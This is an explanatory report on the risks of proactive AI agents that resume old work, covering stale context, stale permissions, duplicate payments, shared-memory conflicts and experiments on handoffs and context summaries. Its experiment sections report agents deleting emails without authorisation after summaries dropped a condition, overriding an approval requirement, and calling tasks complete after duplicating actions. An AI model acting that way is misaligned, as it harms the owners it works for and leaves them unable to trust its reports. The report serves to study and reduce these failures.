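# Risks of proactive AI agents that resume old work and coordinate without people

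## How proactive agents find, resume and share work

A proactive AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as email, a web browser or a code editor, and can begin a task without a new request from a person. Most people first used language models as chat assistants, which answer a question and then do nothing until the user types again. Between messages, the user reads the answer, judges whether it is good and takes it to where it is needed. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots* gives the example of choosing dinner, where a chatbot recommends restaurants but an agent can go through the delivery services, build an itemised cart for each option with estimated tax and tip, and send back the comparison.

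During 2026, several large AI companies released proactive agents, which began to pick up work that people had dropped. Most of the risks are ordinary mistakes. An agent may act on outdated information, use access that someone granted for another purpose, or undo what another agent has just done. People make these mistakes too, but usually around other people, who catch some of them.

### One cycle of an always-on agent

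An always-on agent is a proactive agent that sleeps between short periods of work and carries stored state from one period to the next. It is called always-on because it seems that way to the user. According to *Building always-on agents* (2026), a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, such an agent spends most of its time asleep. *Long-running agents*, documentation from Cloudflare, which hosts this kind of software, gives the example of 10,000 agents that are each active 1% of the time, so about 100 are running at any moment.

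Suppose an agent handles a small firm's correspondence with suppliers, and a supplier's email arrives at night. The email is an event that wakes the agent, as a timer or a webhook (an automatic notice from another program) would. The platform loads records of earlier work, such as notes, open tasks and perhaps the transcript of the last exchange with this supplier. The model then reads the email and calls tools one at a time, using each result to choose the next, until it has finished or needs something it cannot get. It writes down what it did and what is still open, reports to its owner, and stops until the next event. Anthropic calls each such stretch of work a run, and the surrounding transcript of messages and tool calls a session.

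Cloudflare's list of what agents typically wait for includes human approvals, which take hours to days, and scheduled wake-ups, which can be minutes to months away. Saved data and schedules survive the wait, but anything the program held only in working memory can vanish. When the agent wakes, it has only what the last run wrote down and whatever it looks up. Suppose the last run was on Tuesday and the supplier's contract ended on Wednesday. If nobody recorded the change where the agent reads, Friday's run will start as if the contract were still in force.

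Computers have run jobs on timers for decades, and those jobs also have no information about what happened between runs. Proactive agents differ in how they respond to unexpected errors. aicentral's *The Agentic Runtime* compares a traditional scheduled job with the "routines" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A routine is a stored prompt with a code repository and a trigger. Each trigger starts a full session with a reasoning model, so a routine that hits an unexpected error tries another approach instead of halting. That is a large part of its usefulness, but it also removes the crude safeguard of a script that stops when changed conditions break it.

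Always-on agents are an older idea that has come back, and Anthropic gives two reasons. The first is that its models have become cheaper to use. When Anthropic replaced Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 on one benchmark of long coding tasks, the cost of each solved task fell by 78%, while the saving on typical workloads was 40%. The second is that newer models interpret users' intentions more accurately and are better at checking in at the right times. The second reason matters far more for safety, but it is Anthropic's own assessment of its models.

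### The five parts

The guide names five parts that developers build around the model: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox.

Anthropic recommends that every source of events write to an event inbox, a durable list (usually a database table) from which a background worker picks events up. If sources called the agent directly, two events that arrived together could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. The inbox also records the status of each event, which makes it possible to discard duplicates.

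Timers and similar triggers let an agent start working when nobody has written to it. Claude Tag is the version of Claude that works in Slack, a workplace chat program. According to Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds*, a team can have it post on a schedule, watch a channel, or follow a proposed code change and respond when it is updated. It can also set tasks for itself. A timer goes off as scheduled even if the reason for setting it no longer holds.

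Agents use memory to carry information from one run to the next. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Tag keeps notes for each Slack channel, and notes it saves to the workspace from a public channel are available in every channel of that workspace. Stored information that several agents or sessions read and write is called shared memory. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a feature called "dreaming", which reorganises memory between sessions and combines what different agents have learned. Shared memory lets a team explain its conventions once, but it also makes an error in a shared note available to every agent or session that reads it until someone corrects it.

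Memory is one ingredient of context, which means everything the agent takes into account when it acts: instructions, messages, stored notes and the results of its tools. Context that was correct when recorded but no longer matches the world or the user's wishes is stale context. It need not be old. Anthropic documents several ways in which it can arise within one Slack conversation:

- If someone deletes a reply that Claude has already read, Claude gets no notice and keeps the version it read. To take back an instruction, the person has to write a new reply.
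- A running thread keeps the custom instructions it started with, even if an administrator changes them an hour later. New threads get the new ones.
- When Claude posts a message into a second channel, replies under that message do not reach the session that sent it. A colleague who answers "we cancelled this yesterday" may be correcting nobody.

A permission scope is the set of actions, data, places and times that an agent's permission covers. For example, "read this calendar until Friday" has a narrow scope, while "manage my email" has a very wide one. Security engineers have long followed the rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its current task needs. This rule is hard to apply to proactive agents because nobody knows in advance what their next task will be. An agent that looks for forgotten work also needs access to many places. *OpenAI's Dots explained*, from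 The Indian Express, observes that personal agents in general work best when users grant broad access to their data, apps and accounts.

Agent identity means an account and credentials that belong to the agent and not to a particular person. In a Slack channel, Claude Tag uses its own account in the company's systems, which Anthropic's *Tag Claude in Slack* describes as "not a borrowed login", and the system logs every use of a credential. In a private message, it works through the user's personal connections, and other systems generally attribute the work to that user. If an employee gives the same instruction in both places, the records can therefore attribute the work to the agent in one case and to the employee in the other.

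The last part, the outbox, governs how work reaches people, so it matters a good deal to anyone hoping to catch a mistake in time. On longer tasks, Claude Tag posts a checklist and ticks items off by editing that message. Slack does not notify anyone of edits, so the thread can look frozen while, as Anthropic puts it, the list is still moving.

### How dropped work comes back

Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched on 23 June 2026, is one of the two products that most clearly show agents returning to forgotten work. *Introducing Claude Tag* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an optional setting called "ambient" behaviour. With this setting on, Claude passes on information that it judges people might need, and follows up on threads or tasks that have gone quiet without a resolution. The tool also makes it easier to leave work half done because, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a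 tool that works like a virtual employee* (2026), everyone in a company can use one shared Claude and pass unfinished tasks to one another through it. Such a transfer between people, sessions or agents is called a handoff.

People may stop replying to a thread because everybody forgot about it, because two of them settled the question over lunch, or because the manager decided to drop the idea without embarrassing its author. These cases look much alike in the written record, which is all the agent has to go on.

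In August Anthropic gave Claude more context for deciding when to respond unprompted. Previously, a small classifier made a yes-or-no decision about each new message alone. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) gives the example of two engineers, Priya and Devon. Priya posts a theory about a bug and Devon posts evidence that bears on it, but neither asks for anything. The classifier would not have responded to either message. The new version considers the messages together, opens a thread, starts an investigation and brings both engineers in. In other cases it can reply briefly in place, add the message to work already under way, or stay silent. Anthropic reports that Claude became roughly 30% better at judging when to respond unprompted, and says it grades these choices partly on whether a person would be better suited to reply. It does not report how often the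 unprompted work was unwelcome, before or after the change.

OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, on 29 September. In one of the company's examples, a tester had written an article for a publication and forgotten to bill for it. The tester's Dot noticed, prepared an invoice and sent it after getting approval. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* retells the story from OpenAI's launch material, so it is a success that the company picked. The example is still useful because every stage is visible. The agent had to connect the article with a missing bill, which is weak evidence of an oversight because the writer might have billed through an agency or waived the fee as a favour. Asking for approval gave the tester, the one person who would know, a chance to correct the agent. Between assignments, Dots look for such opportunities in a background mode with read-only tools.

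*OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) dates Meta's consumer app, Muse, to 8 September. Muse helps people book travel and manage their email, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. The app is free, and Meta plans to make money by taking a cut of transactions. The market research firm Sensor Tower put its downloads at about 2.8 million in the first two weeks, The Indian Express reported. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has built an open-source prototype for programmers. *DeepSeek Wants Coding Agents to Stop Waiting for Instructions* (Smith, 2026) describes it as an always-on system that coordinates several AI workers, responds to events in a software project and can start fixing a bug without a prompt.

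By early December 2026, these tools were widely but unevenly available. On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers of the Plus plan, which costs $20 a month, and extended them to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Pro and Business customers also had access. OpenAI describes Dots as on by default for Enterprise customers, but *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports a free trial until 13 January, with the default starting then. ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers by OpenAI's count (dpa-AFX, *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation*, 2026). Muse had not reached European consumers. Claude Tag was open to organisations on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, and Claude Duet, the company's always-on assistant, had been available as a research preview since 21 October. DeepSeek's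 system was still a prototype.

### Reminding, drafting and acting

An agent that "follows up" on a task may remind someone that the task is open, draft an email or invoice for a person to send, or act itself, for example by sending the invoice or changing a calendar or database. A mistaken reminder usually takes only a moment's attention, though it can also set a colleague working on something the team had abandoned. A mistaken draft wastes more time, and a tired person may approve it without much thought, but the error stays within the organization until someone sends the draft. Once the agent has acted, other people may have begun to rely on the result, and correcting it takes further action and perhaps an apology.

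Real agents mix these levels. Tom's Guide's *I built a Claude agent to manage my inbox* describes a task that scans a Gmail inbox every hour. Claude can write replies, but the user must review and send each one. The same prompt instructs Claude to add invitations directly to the calendar, so in a single run it drafts in one application and acts in the other. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) describes a similar mix in the journalist Casey Newton's trial of a Dot. The Dot drafted an email to a lawyer about a vacation policy, and it declined a radio show's request that clashed with Newton's schedule. The refusal was probably right, but a calendar does not show which appointments its owner would be willing to move for a radio show.

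### What the person in the middle did

Before AI agents, it was normally a person who found a forgotten task, such as an assistant going through old files or a colleague taking over a project. That person did the task and three other jobs that weren't in anyone's instructions.

Resuming old work safely requires noticing what has changed since it stopped. A human assistant who finds an unsent letter from March knows that it is now June and that the addressee has left the company. An agent can lose track even of its own work. *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) describes an agent that guides a new employee through two weeks of paperwork and equipment orders. According to this tutorial, when such an agent pauses for three days and resumes with a huge conversation history, the model frequently "remembers" approvals that nobody gave,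 or skips steps that it assumes are complete. Saboo and Dong work at Google and are reporting what they have seen in practice, without a count. Their remedy is to store the state of the process explicitly, apart from the chat. That should help an agent know which step it had reached, but the agent still wouldn't know that the new employee has since accepted a job elsewhere unless something in the process checks.

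People who passed work along also questioned whether requests were authorized. If a new colleague asks a finance clerk for the payroll file, the clerk will want to know why, and who agreed to it. In a Claude Tag channel, an administrator sets access in advance. Everyone in the channel works with the same access, and Anthropic notes that this access is the same whether a person or a schedule started the task. This arrangement is simple and easy to audit, but it only determines whether the channel can reach the payroll system. It leaves out the clerk's check on whether this person should have this file today. Someone can read the logs afterward to reconstruct who asked for what, but by then the file has gone out.

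Anyone in a Slack thread can steer Claude's work there, including people who did not start it, so Claude may receive conflicting requests. In Anthropic's example, a user named Jordan asks for a summary of launch preparations and a colleague, Sam, asks for vendor quotes to be added. Those requests are compatible, but Jordan might instead ask for the venue contract to be sent while Sam asks for it to be held. A human assistant would talk to one of them. An event inbox can put the two messages in order, but the order does not determine whose request takes priority, and the agent has to recognise the conflict before it can ask about it.

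With several agents, the conflicting requests may never reach the same one. Two Claude Tag threads in the same channel are separate sessions that do not share state directly. OpenAI expects users eventually to have teams of Dots. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users* describes early internal tests of specialist Dots, with their own identity and credentials, for procurement, invoice processing, customer support and contracting. One company's billing agent could send an invoice to another company's purchasing agent. Each could follow its own records correctly, and if the two sets of records disagreed, there might be no person who had read both.

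## Theory: why delay, broad access and missing review multiply harm

A program can make a correct decision and still do harm if the facts change before it acts. Security engineers call this flaw time-of-check to time-of-use, and Bishop and Dilger described it in 1996 in programs that open files. Suppose a program confirms that a user may write to a file and then opens it. Between those two steps, an attacker can replace the file with a link to the system's password list, and the program will overwrite the passwords.

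Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, apply the idea to AI agents, which read something with one tool call and act on it with a later one. They checked 66 everyday tasks from an existing test suite by hand and found 56 in which a later call relied on something that an earlier call had read and that could change in between. This figure counts opportunities for error, and the 66 tasks already excluded those with only one tool call, so it is a poor guide to how often agents go wrong. In a simulated Slack workspace, the gap between the two calls averaged 1.7 seconds, and merging them into one operation cut it to 0.07 seconds. An always-on agent may act weeks after reading. Merging tool calls doesn't help when the agent relies on a note from an earlier run, so it has to check the facts again.

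A precondition check is a test, made just before an action, that the facts justifying it still hold. It leaves less time for those facts to change before the action, but they can still change after the test. To prevent this, the system that performs the action has to run the test as part of the same operation. *Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) proposes treating an agent's finished work as a proposal. A central service compares the facts and policies behind the work with the current ones, and makes the agent redo anything stale. This covers only facts that somebody listed in advance and keeps up to date. Rechecking can also fail because of the agent's own memory. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) points out that a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because the memory system retrieves it more readily.

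### Permissions go stale too

The rule of least privilege goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They also wrote that a system with a fixed list of who may do what is fairly easy to design, but becomes much more complex if people and running programs can change that list over time.

Suppose that on Monday an agent needs to read one supplier's invoices and gets exactly that access. If nobody revokes that access when the task ends on Friday, the agent will have more access than it needs, even though its permissions haven't changed.

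Excess access is common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which users and programs exercised only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents' permissions could fit their tasks more closely. Companies assigned access by job role because nobody could reissue a person's permissions for every task, but an agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the necessary permissions when someone assigns the task. The argument is weaker for a proactive agent, which may write the task description itself after finding an old note. If the note is out of date, the software will work out permissions for the wrong task.

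Expiry dates on permissions help, but less for fast agents. According to *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026), when a system honours a revoked permission until it expires, the exposure grows with the agent's speed multiplied by the permission's lifetime. At 100 calls a minute, an agent can make 6,000 unauthorised calls in an hour. The paper favours limiting the number of operations. An agent that is inactive most of the time needs both this limit and an expiry date, because a permission for ten actions would otherwise still be valid next year if unused.

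An agent can confirm that the facts behind a task are unchanged without confirming that it still has permission to act. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares a software release with its owner's approval. The owner then withdraws the approval, but the files and their destination stay the same, so a check for changed files passes and the release goes out against the owner's wishes.

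Software can check that an approval is live and that it matches the current version, and still make a mistake if it checks these separately. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves on to version 8, and the manager approves the change again but then withdraws the new approval. A check for any live approval finds the one for version 7, and a check for any approval of the current version finds the withdrawn one for version 8. Both checks pass, although no live approval covers version 8.

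When a system stores a user's approval and applies it to later actions, the facts behind that approval have more time to change. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. Delay explains five of them, in which an approval stayed in force after something it depended on had changed, such as a script that was rewritten. In the other 12, nothing had changed, and the approval had never covered what the agent did.

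### A simple model of expected loss

Delay, broad access and missing review do more harm together than apart. A simple formula, which is an illustration and not a forecast, shows why:

expected loss = P(context has changed) × P(nobody catches it) × reachable damage

Reachable damage is the cost of the harm that the agent's access would let it do by acting on the outdated context.

Suppose an agent at a small manufacturer finds a three-week-old note to close a supplier's account. The plan depended on switching to a new supplier. The firm has since postponed the switch, but nobody recorded this where the agent would read it. Closing the account now would interrupt deliveries and cost $50,000.

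Suppose the chance of a change like this is 10% in any week. The chance that the plan stays unchanged for three weeks is 0.9³, or 72.9%, so the chance that it has changed is 27.1%.

| Arrangement | Context has changed | Nobody catches it | Reachable damage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent closes the account, no review | 27.1% | 100% | $50,000 | $13,550 |
| Agent closes the account, reviewer catches 80% of errors | 27.1% | 20% | $50,000 | $2,710 |
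| Agent can only suspend the account, no review | 27.1% | 100% | $1,000 | $271 |
| Agent can only suspend the account, reviewer catches 80% of errors | 27.1% | 20% | $1,000 | $54 |

With these numbers, the reviewer cuts the expected loss by a factor of five, and the narrower permission cuts it by a factor of fifty. A longer delay increases the loss. If the note were twelve weeks old, the chance of a change would be 72%, and the expected loss without review would be about $35,900. Asking whether the migration has finished would avoid most of the loss in every row.

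### Retries and duplicate actions

An agent that returns to unfinished work also may not know whether its earlier actions went through. Suppose it sends a payment and the connection times out. The request may never have arrived, or the bank may have paid and the confirmation got lost. Paying again risks paying twice, and giving up may leave the bill unpaid.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking the account first cannot always prevent a double payment. The agent may find no payment and pay again while the original request is still on its way. Until that request arrives, the agent cannot tell whether it is slow or lost. Any rule that makes the agent pay again after a lost request will therefore also make it pay twice when a request is slow enough. Waiting helps only if the service guarantees a maximum delay, and few do.

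Li tested nine models in a simulation with 25,930 episodes. When only the confirmation was lost, so checking could show whether the action had gone through, the stronger models duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. The rate rose to 56% when the original request was still on its way, and to 74% when the network delivered one request twice. Models did better with no way to check than with an unreliable one. When a service offered no record of past actions, the stronger models usually asked a person and duplicated 13% of actions, compared with 28% to 31% when they could check. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, which would give its owner little reason to investigate.

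The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label on a request that lets the service recognise a repeat and ignore it. When every service in Li's simulation accepted keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. But the retry has to carry the same key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and a rounded time.

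A language model writes a repeated request afresh, whereas a conventional program resends identical content. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the new version may differ in content and form. If the software recomputes the key, "Payment for invoice 1182" and "Invoice 1182, March" will count as two payments. The time will also have changed if an agent resumes days later, and the agent's identity will have changed after a handoff. The software should therefore store the key with the task and reuse it.

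Models rarely change keys while they can still see their first attempt. When agents in Li's study retried slow requests, they reused the original key 432 times and invented a new one twice. *ACRFence* (2026) covers a harder case, in which a crash returns an agent to a saved point before its last action, and the agent then repeats a payment under a new reference number. Duplicates occurred in all 10 trials with such a restore and in none of the 10 without one. The experiment was small and used one model, but an agent that resumes work with incomplete notes is in much the same position.

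### Agents that share records

When several agents use the same records, each can make the others' context stale. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) divides an agent's work into reading shared records, generating a plan and writing the result. In Khan's example, a flight-booking agent reads that a trip is on 14 June. While it drafts the reservation, the traveller moves the trip to 21 June through another agent. The flight agent then books a flight for 14 June. Khan calls this kind of stale read "stale-generation" because the record changes while the model is generating its plan.

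A lost update happens when two agents start from the same version of a record and the one that saves last erases the other's changes. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) demonstrates a case that also involves a stale permission. Session A reads a protected file and requests approval to change it. While A waits, session B gets its own approval and saves a newer version. When A's approval comes through, the software confirms that the permission is valid but doesn't compare versions, so it overwrites B's work. The demonstration ran once, so it shows only that the failure is possible.

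Databases have long had defences against both errors. A program can lock a record while working on it, or the database can reject a write if the record has changed since the program read it. Locks are awkward for agents because a model may take minutes to generate a plan while everyone else waits, and they are useless for an agent that pauses for three weeks between reading and writing. Khan shows that a consistent snapshot of the records is not enough either, because it can be out of date by the time the agent writes.

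In March 2026, *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) observed that nobody had formally defined consistency for memory that several agents share. Khan's paper followed in June. Besides stale generation, it defines three errors:

- An agent builds on another agent's work that is later retracted.
- Tool actions take effect in the wrong order.
- An agent plans to use a tool that has since disappeared.

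Khan arranges these into five levels of protection, each ruling out one more error than the level below, and uses proof-checking software to show that systems can achieve every level. Khan describes the errors as versions of known database problems.

The proofs treat a model's output as fully determined by its input, which is not true of most deployed agents. In tests with real models, stale generation occurred in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions on three workloads, but Khan engineered the 1% and 100% cases, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary use. The overhead figures are more informative. Rejecting writes based on records that had since changed added about 8% to the text that models processed in one workload, while locking raised it to as much as 2.3 times the original. Khan also reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance.

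### The compounding argument

People often explain the failures of long unattended runs by multiplying the accuracy of each step. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, who warned that a system with 95% accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If every step has to succeed, the chance of success is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

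*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that the same arithmetic can support optimism, because a small improvement in accuracy per step allows much longer tasks. If each step succeeds with probability p, a run of H steps succeeds with probability p^H, which falls to one half at H = ln 0.5 / ln p. That is between 13 and 14 steps at 95% accuracy, about 69 at 99% and about 693 at 99.9%.

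Both conclusions depend on errors being independent and uncorrected. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested this by giving models subtasks one at a time and then in chains of up to 20. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks. Under those assumptions, it should have passed about 35% of the longest chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checks only the final result and the earlier results that later steps depended on. This can miss a wrong email sent in the middle of a run, so an owner who cares about such errors would want stricter grading.

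Errors also cluster. In software engineering tasks, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that agents got a step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. If each step depended only on the one before, average accuracy would be 95.2%. At that accuracy, 37% of 20-step runs would have no mistakes if errors were independent, but 53% would with clustering, because the mistakes are concentrated in fewer runs.

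Mistakes seem to cause more mistakes, though some of the clustering may reflect harder tasks. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's accuracy fell after researchers inserted wrong outputs into its history. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent compounding of errors a useful baseline but not a confirmed law, and concludes that runs tend to go either well or disastrously.

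Correcting errors can matter more than preventing them. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error or beyond repair. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of ending up beyond repair. If nothing corrects errors, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps without ending up beyond repair. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive. With the same chance of recovery but twice the rate of new errors, about 43% would still survive.

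### Where the loss model fails

The loss formula also assumes independence, since it uses the same weekly chance of change for every plan. But people often drop a task because something has changed. The postponed migration, for example, may be why nobody closed the supplier's account. An agent that searches for abandoned work will find many such cases, so the true probability could be well above 27.1%.

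The assumption that the reviewer catches 80% of errors is just as doubtful. A person who catches most errors may miss this one if the agent presents only the old note. If the reviewer caught only 20% of such cases, the expected loss would be $10,840 instead of $2,710. Wang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks.

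The damage an agent can cause is hard to estimate because permissions combine. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes an agent that cannot read sensitive data but can approve another agent's access to it. Reviewing each permission separately could miss that. The cost of an action can also depend on whether a person reviews it afterward. A suspended account costs $1,000 only if someone notices and restores it soon. If nobody does, the suspension may become as expensive as closing the account.

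An average also doesn't show how the losses are distributed. Without review, the firm in the example loses nothing 73% of the time and $50,000 the other 27%. If agents managing a hundred accounts rely on the same outdated note in shared memory, they may all fail on the same night.

The formula counts only the harm from acting, so an agent that never acts would score best. But leaving the account open also has costs, such as monthly fees or a contract that renews automatically. A firm would have to compare those costs with the expected loss before deciding how much the agent may do alone.

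## Experiments on resuming unfinished work from old context

An agent that returns to old work can go wrong in three ways that look alike from outside. In the earlier example, an agent closes a supplier's account because of an old note. Its context may have been missing something, such as the manager's wish to approve the closure first. The context may have been outdated because the firm had since postponed the switch to a new supplier. Or the agent may have had a record of the postponement in its context and closed the account anyway. Fuller notes help with missing context and fresh checks help with outdated context, but an agent that ignores correct context may ignore both. It is often unclear which of these caused a real failure, but experiments can help separate them because researchers control exactly what the agent can see.

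### Taking over half-finished software

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, tested missing context by interrupting agents partway through programming tasks. They took 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source projects, each with tests that show whether a fix works. An agent running Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, began each task. The researchers stopped it at three points: after its first change to the source code, its first test result, and its first change following a failed test. All 75 tasks reached the first two points and 31 reached the third, which made 181 interrupted tasks.

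A second agent then took over with the original request and the files exactly as the first had left them. It also received one of four levels of information about the earlier work:

- nothing more than the files
- the complete log of what the first agent did and saw
- a free-form summary of that log
- a structured note, with fixed fields for matters such as the changed files, the latest test result, remaining doubts and the suggested next action

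Qwen, Google's Gemma and Mistral's Devstral took over in turn, making 2,172 attempts in total. The table shows how often each model ended with a working solution and the median number of steps it took, counting both its actions and the results its tools returned.

| Inherited information | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4%, 99 steps | 42.5%, 49 steps | 34.3%, 175 steps |
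| Complete log | 52.5%, 41 steps | 49.2%, 21 steps | 49.2%, 73 steps |
| Free-form summary | 51.4%, 53 steps | 44.2%, 33 steps | 43.6%, 123 steps |
| Structured note | 50.8%, 55 steps | 43.6%, 39 steps | 44.8%, 125 steps |

Inherited history saved effort much more reliably than it improved results. It cut the number of steps by 20% to 59% and the amount of text the models read by 42% to 63%, though these figures exclude the work of writing the notes. Agents with only the files had to rerun tests and work out why the code had changed. The complete log raised the success rate of all three models. The two kinds of notes clearly helped only Devstral; with the notes, the gains for Qwen and Gemma were small enough to be due to chance. The opening prompt was about nine times as long with the log as with the notes, but agents with the log explored less afterwards and so read less in total than agents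 with only the files.

The success rates overstate how well the agents resumed unfinished work. In 61 of the 181 cases, the first agent had already solved the problem when the researchers stopped it, so its successor only had to leave the solution intact. These cases account for 54 of Qwen's 84 successes with files alone. In the 110 cases where work remained and nothing was broken, successors completed 14% to 24% with files alone, and 24% to 28% with the kind of history that worked best for each model.

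The solved cases matter because an always-on agent may well pick up a task that somebody has quietly finished. Devstral broke a finished solution in 14 of 61 cases when it had only the files, but just once when it had a free-form summary.

KC and Budathoki also found that notes can mislead. Some successors trusted the first agent's mistaken interpretation and continued in the wrong direction, and some short notes summarized the work but omitted a crucial warning or test command. This happened even though every successor had instructions to treat the notes as history and check important claims against the files. An agent without those instructions might trust its notes more.

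The files did not change between the interruption and the takeover, the request remained valid, and any accurate notes were still accurate. The study therefore measures the harm caused by missing context, but does not test what happens when someone changes the project in the meantime.

### How a condition drops out of a summary

Agents also hand work over to themselves when a long task fills the model's context window. This is the amount of text the model can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). The software then usually asks the model to summarise the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary, a process developers call compaction. The summary has to preserve the goal, progress and next steps for the work to continue, but it still makes sense without a condition such as "wait for my approval", so such conditions are easier to lose.

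Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until they said so. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before the first summary of its context. After that summary, the researchers sent a message such as "continue", which authorised no deletions, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions.

Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the condition. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped it (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%), so missing context explains most but not all of the deletions. When the researchers repeated the condition in their first message after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

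The researchers also inserted 15 different conditions into long conversations, and the compaction methods they tested kept 17% of them on average. The experiment's design may explain part of this loss, because many of the long conversations were made by joining unrelated ones, and a summariser could reasonably treat a rule from the first as irrelevant to the last. But no method kept more than 28.6% of the conditions that occurred naturally in software tasks.

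Stronger models also lose rules when their context is summarized. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had several leading models rebuild existing programs under three rules against copying the original, using the internet and submitting unoriginal work. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. Compacting the context earlier barely changed the task scores of the models with the largest context windows. Those agents could reread their own code from disk, but the rules existed only in the conversation. A developer who checks only whether the program works would miss the loss. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

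The resulting harm depends on whether the agent can take a forbidden action. In an example from *The Missing Boundary* (2026), an agent has to restore a failing service. Its summary keeps the goal and mentions an earlier version it could go back to, but omits the requirement to wait for the release owner's approval. In these experiments, agents overstepped such limits 87% of the time when the summary omitted them, and never when it kept them. The inbox agent overstepped omitted limits 37% of the time, so neither rate reliably predicts what would happen in other situations.

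Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested a fairly simple remedy. A separate program extracted the user's conditions and attached them to every summary, which preserved more than 90% of the conditions. When the researchers then asked models to choose between obeying a condition and breaking it, the models obeyed in 93% to 96% of cases.

### Stored facts that went out of date

Memory that lasts across sessions involves more steps. The software extracts a fact from a conversation and saves it, often in shortened form. When a new request arrives, the software searches for similar stored text and adds the closest matches to the context. The model then decides how to use them. Similarity is a poor guide to which version of a fact is current, because the old and new versions resemble the request about equally.

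*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested whether searching a memory returns the current version of a fact, using 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020. In one example, the memory contains a statement that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and a later one that he rides for TotalEnergies, and the question is which team he rides for now. An ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions in the final test. Since most facts had about two versions, choosing at random would have worked about as well.

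Sorting the two closest matches by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time, but the old version stayed in the results. One of the two models tested did worse with the sorted results than with the unsorted ones. In another comparison, two memory systems returned the same first result for every question, but one also returned superseded versions. When the results showed no dates, these extra versions lowered the two models' accuracy by 29.5 and 65.6 percentage points.

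Overwriting the old version avoids the problem if the software recognises that two notes concern the same fact. A method that matched full names found the current version 97.2% of the time when every note used the full name, but only 16.9% of the time when later notes used a short form such as the surname, as people normally do.

Murshed's facts contradict each other openly, but Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios for *STALE* in which a later remark makes an earlier one obsolete without mentioning it. In one, a user talks about cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The researchers then asked three kinds of question. In this example, they asked directly whether the user still cycled to work, requested a commuting plan for the week, and requested a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", which assumes the old fact still holds.

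The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall, and the next best got 31.3%. Gemini's results depended heavily on the question:

| Type of question | New remark concerns the same matter (such as a new address) | New remark concerns a related matter (such as the broken leg) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks directly about the old fact | 92% | 69% |
| Asks for a plan without mentioning the fact | 71% | 55% |
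| Assumes the old fact is true | 30% | 14% |

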